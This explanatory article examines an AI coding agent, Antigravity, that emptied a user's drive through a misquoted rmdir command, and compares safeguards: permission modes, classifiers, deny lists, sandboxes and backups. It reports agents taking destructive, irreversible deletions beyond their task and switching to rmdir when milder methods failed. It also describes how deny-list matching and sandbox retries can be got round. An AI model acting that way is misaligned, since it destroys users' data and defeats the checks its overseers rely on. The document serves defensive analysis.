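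Users do seem to read plans more carefully. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Antigravity can also show plans for review, but a plan to clear the cache would have looked fine to Tassos, because the error was in the command.

Many Antigravity users wanted no prompts at all. Some add-ons accept the agent's requests automatically, and a user on Google's forum counted at least 19 of them, the two most popular with about 288,000 and 266,000 downloads. *Now..Auto-Accept works inside Agent Manager....(50k+ downloads)*, written by the creator of another add-on, reports more than 54,000 downloads after about a month. These numbers are only a rough guide to popularity, because Pluto Security warns that download counts on Open VSX, a public registry of add-ons for code editors, are easy to inflate. Some of the demand came from people who had turned on automatic execution but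 still got prompts, a fault that one user reported in *Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026).

### The model's own judgement

Under the Auto setting, the agent decided whether to ask for permission before running a command. Unlike a fixed software rule, which treats the same command the same way every time, a model's decision can vary between sessions because it depends on the conversation so far and on what the model predicts the command will do.

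A workaround that a Windows user posted in *Error executing cascade step* hints at how this worked. The user had told the agent never to set a value called `SafeToAutoRun` to true when it ran a command. If that is the real mechanism, the model that wrote each command also marked it as safe. A model that didn't know how PowerShell would read its quotation marks would have written a faulty command and also marked it as safe.

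Auto might still have helped. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept* includes an older description, from March 2026, in which Auto ran harmless commands by itself but asked before deletions such as `rm -rf`, the Linux counterpart of `rmdir /s /q`. Agentpedia has since warned that it couldn't verify everything in that version. If Auto treated `rmdir` the same way, it would have asked Tassos to approve the command, and he could have stopped the deletion if he had spotted the error.

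A forum commenter described an attempt to reproduce the deletion under tighter permissions. The agent refused, saying that its "instructions" prevented it from running the command. The commenter concluded that Antigravity was passing the restriction to the model as text when the program itself should have blocked the command. The agent's wording doesn't prove this, because a model can describe a software block in the same way. The distinction matters because a model can overlook an instruction or fail to see that it applies.

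Agentpedia's *Antigravity Dangerous Commands* recommends adding a rule to the project's `GEMINI.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent, that it must never run `rmdir /s /q` on the root of a drive. That rule might have stopped the agent from issuing that command directly. It would not have helped with the quoting fault, because the agent would have identified the target as a cache folder.

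In newer products, a second model makes the decision, so the agent at least isn't judging its own work. Anthropic's classifier, a model that labels commands safe or unsafe, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the test that Hyrax describes. It did far better than the human testers, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. It still let through 116 commands, which is a lot when one command can empty a drive. The overall rate also doesn't show how well the classifier handles misquoted Windows commands.

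### Deny lists

The deny list still applied under Turbo, so an entry for `rmdir` should have made Antigravity ask before running the plain command. Antigravity checked commands against the list by comparing text. According to Google's documentation, it split each command into pieces at the spaces. In PowerShell, an entry matched if its pieces appeared next to each other anywhere in the command. In Linux and macOS shells, the pieces had to come at the start of the command.

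The quoting fault might have stopped that entry from matching. The suspect commands begin `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q`, and splitting this at the spaces makes the third piece `"rmdir`, with a quotation mark, instead of `rmdir`. An entry for `/s /q` would have matched, but hardly anyone would think of adding it. Google's documentation doesn't explain how Antigravity treated quotation marks, so the `rmdir` entry may still have worked. Google later fixed a bug in Antigravity's command-line version that stopped allow-list entries with quoted text from matching.

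Even with perfect matching, an entry for `rmdir` wouldn't cover `rd`, a Python script that deletes files, or PowerShell's own deletion command. When Codex emptied a user's F: drive in February 2026, the deletion was inside a script, so a filter that checked only the command to start the script would have missed it.

An allow list is safer than a deny list because forgetting to include a command leads only to an unnecessary prompt, whereas a dangerous command left off a deny list can run without approval. However, an allow list also produces more prompts, which increases approval fatigue.

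Google has since strengthened deny rules, which now block an action in every mode and can include patterns, according to Agentpedia. But the sample rules that Agentpedia adapted from Google's documentation deny `rm -rf` and `sudo`, which are Linux and macOS commands, and include no Windows deletion command, so they would not protect a Windows user from `rmdir`.

### Sandboxes

A program has to go through the operating system to delete a file. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each file's location against a list of permitted folders and blocks changes anywhere else. This check happens after the shell has interpreted the command, so it doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the command or what it meant to delete.

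This kind of refusal produced the "access denied" messages in the Cursor deletion of 15 June 2026. A sandbox extends the same protection to everything outside the project.

A sandbox limited to the project folder would have saved Tassos's photos. It might not have saved the program he was writing, because the agent needed write access to that folder, which was also on D:. A sandbox would not have helped if he had opened the whole drive as his project.

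Sandboxes also don't contain everything an agent does. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that when the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox after a classifier has reviewed it. In a case like this one, the sandbox would block the deletion, but the agent might treat that as an ordinary permissions problem and retry. The classifier would then have to notice the bad quotation marks. Zed, which makes a code editor, points out that an agent can change a build file inside the project, and the user may later run that file outside the sandbox. Zed is worried about malicious agents, but a faulty cleanup script could get out of the sandbox in the same way.

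Sandboxes may fail most often because people turn them off. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". The blogger DeepakNess welcomed Antigravity's sandbox at first, then found it "annoying as hell". In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user reported that the sandbox blocked access to every file that Git, the usual version-control program, was set to ignore. Git is normally set to ignore `node_modules`, the folder where Vite keeps its cache, so that version of the sandbox might have blocked the legitimate cleanup too.

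A well-designed sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts, which gives people a better chance of reading the ones that remain. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code the month before Tassos lost his files. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%.

### When Antigravity got one

According to Agentpedia, version 1.21.6 introduced Antigravity's terminal sandbox, which worked only on macOS as of April 2026. The sandbox was "currently disabled by default" and Linux support was coming, according to Google documentation from around that time quoted by DeepakNess.

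On Windows, the early sandbox mostly caused faults. A user reported in *[BUG] Windows* that a bug made Antigravity wrap Windows commands in a tool that exists only on macOS. After version 1.21.6, other users found that every terminal command failed with the message "sandboxing is not supported on Windows".

A Windows sandbox was available by June 2026, about half a year after the deletion. In *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*, a Windows 11 user blamed it for breaking the agent's terminal and unrelated programs such as Discord. Google's June release notes for the command-line version listed fixes to the sandbox's network connection on Windows. According to Agentpedia, by the end of October the sandbox required Windows 11 24H2 or later with the August 2026 update, so Windows 10 users couldn't use it.

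### From Off, Auto and Turbo to the current modes

Google first replaced the three launch values with Request Review, which asks before every command not on the allow list, and Always Proceed, which runs everything not on the deny list. Always Proceed was in use by February 2026. A middle option, Proceed in Sandbox, runs commands without asking as long as they stay inside the sandbox. Google's *Antigravity CLI Changelog* lists it as added in version 1.0.1 of the command-line edition. The middle option therefore came to rely on the operating system instead of the model's judgement.

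The current versions have four permission presets, which Agentpedia describes as follows:

| Preset | Sandbox | Terminal commands | Files within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request Review | Off | Always asks | Project folder |
| Default | On | Run inside the sandbox; asks before running outside | Project and temporary folders |
| Auto (Preview) | On | Run inside the sandbox; automatic check before running outside | Project and temporary folders |
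| Turbo | Off | Run without asking | Whole file system |

Google added a menu of options to the message box on 12 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes*. Under the Auto (Preview) option, a separate agent reviews commands that need to leave the sandbox, and the user must still approve irreversible ones.

The Default setting would probably have saved Tassos's photos. Turbo is still available under its old name, and a hobbyist who picks it today has no more protection than Tassos had, apart from any deny rules.

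The default security mode for new users has been less clear. Andy_Wu1 (2026), in *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, wrote that a fresh installation of the Antigravity IDE started in "Full access", the least restricted of three security modes at the time. The user wanted to switch to Sandboxed mode, but reported that on Windows 10 even a command to write "hello" to a file then hung forever. A Google forum representative could not reproduce the fault.

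The claim about the default is plausible but unconfirmed. In *Antigravity 2.0.3*, users complained in May 2026 that the setting kept changing back to Full access, but one user who checked found that Antigravity had saved the stricter choice and was displaying the wrong one. Andy_Wu1 may have seen the same display bug. The claim doesn't hold for the command-line version. According to Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, that version asked before running commands by default, although its sandbox was off. Full access also didn't necessarily let commands run without approval. When x43 complained of constant prompts in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* in July 2026, x43 was advised to select Full access and then separately set command execution to Always Proceed.

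### How rival tools compare

Cursor has recommended Auto-review mode as its default since 29 May 2026. The mode runs trusted commands immediately, runs others in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier. Cursor also has separate protections against automatic deletion and against changes outside the project. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, however, the sandbox works on Windows only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. That may be why losses continued in June and July despite the new default, although the users' settings are mostly unknown.

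Claude Code now uses its classifier by default on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, but its sandbox is off by default and unavailable on Windows outside WSL2, according to Anthropic's documentation. With default permissions, Codex runs routine commands and asks before it goes online or outside the project, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Codex also has a sandbox that works directly on Windows. For a Windows user without WSL2, Codex and the current Antigravity therefore protect better against this kind of deletion than Claude Code does, provided their sandboxes are on.

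### Getting the files back

A backup would not have stopped the command, but it allows files to be recovered whatever the cause of the loss. Tassos had copies of most of his work on another drive, which probably protected more of it than any Antigravity setting could have once he had chosen Turbo. Agentpedia recommends three copies of important data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy kept elsewhere. It also suggests keeping personal files on a different drive from the project. That would have protected those files well from the quoting fault, which empties only the drive the terminal is using.

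Git is a weaker safeguard than programmers may assume. It keeps earlier versions only of files the user has added to it, so it would not have covered Tassos's photo collection. It stores those versions in a folder inside the project, so a command that empties the drive deletes them too. They survive only if the user has copied them to another drive or an online service.

A snapshot records the state of a disk and can later restore the disk to that state. Agentpedia advises taking one before a long session with an agent, but few people would expect to need one before clearing a cache.

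Antigravity could also have sent deleted files to the Recycle Bin. Tassos could then have restored them in a few clicks, up to the bin's size limit. But this only works if the agent always deletes files that way. Several Cursor agents switched to `rmdir` when a less destructive method failed.

### Whether the losses stopped

The deletions continued after the Windows sandbox appeared, with another by Antigravity in July 2026. David_Alves reported losing a C: drive twice, about two months apart and on different computers. Before the second loss, David_Alves had only asked the agent to close any programs using a project folder, so that the user could delete the folder by hand.

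Recovery software returned about 500,000 unnamed files after the first loss. The second loss erased two months of work, including the Git folders with the latest saved versions. The Google representative who promised an investigation also recommended reporting the problem through Antigravity's feedback tool. No investigation results appear in the thread, and David_Alves did not give the version or permission settings, so it is unclear whether a newer safeguard failed or was never on.

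Another user in the thread with a similar loss wrote that it never happened again after they turned off the agent's access to files outside the project. That setting was already off by default at launch, and Google's documentation describes it as a limit on viewing and editing files and doesn't mention terminal commands. Two months without a deletion would be weak evidence anyway, since David_Alves went about that long between the two losses.

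None of these reports gives a failure rate, which would require a full count of the deletions that went wrong and the number of sessions in which agents deleted files. The number of sessions is unknown. More reports could mean that Antigravity had become more dangerous, or just that more people were using it. Successes are also unlikely to appear on the forum, because a user whose sandbox blocked a bad deletion has little reason to post about it and may not have noticed.
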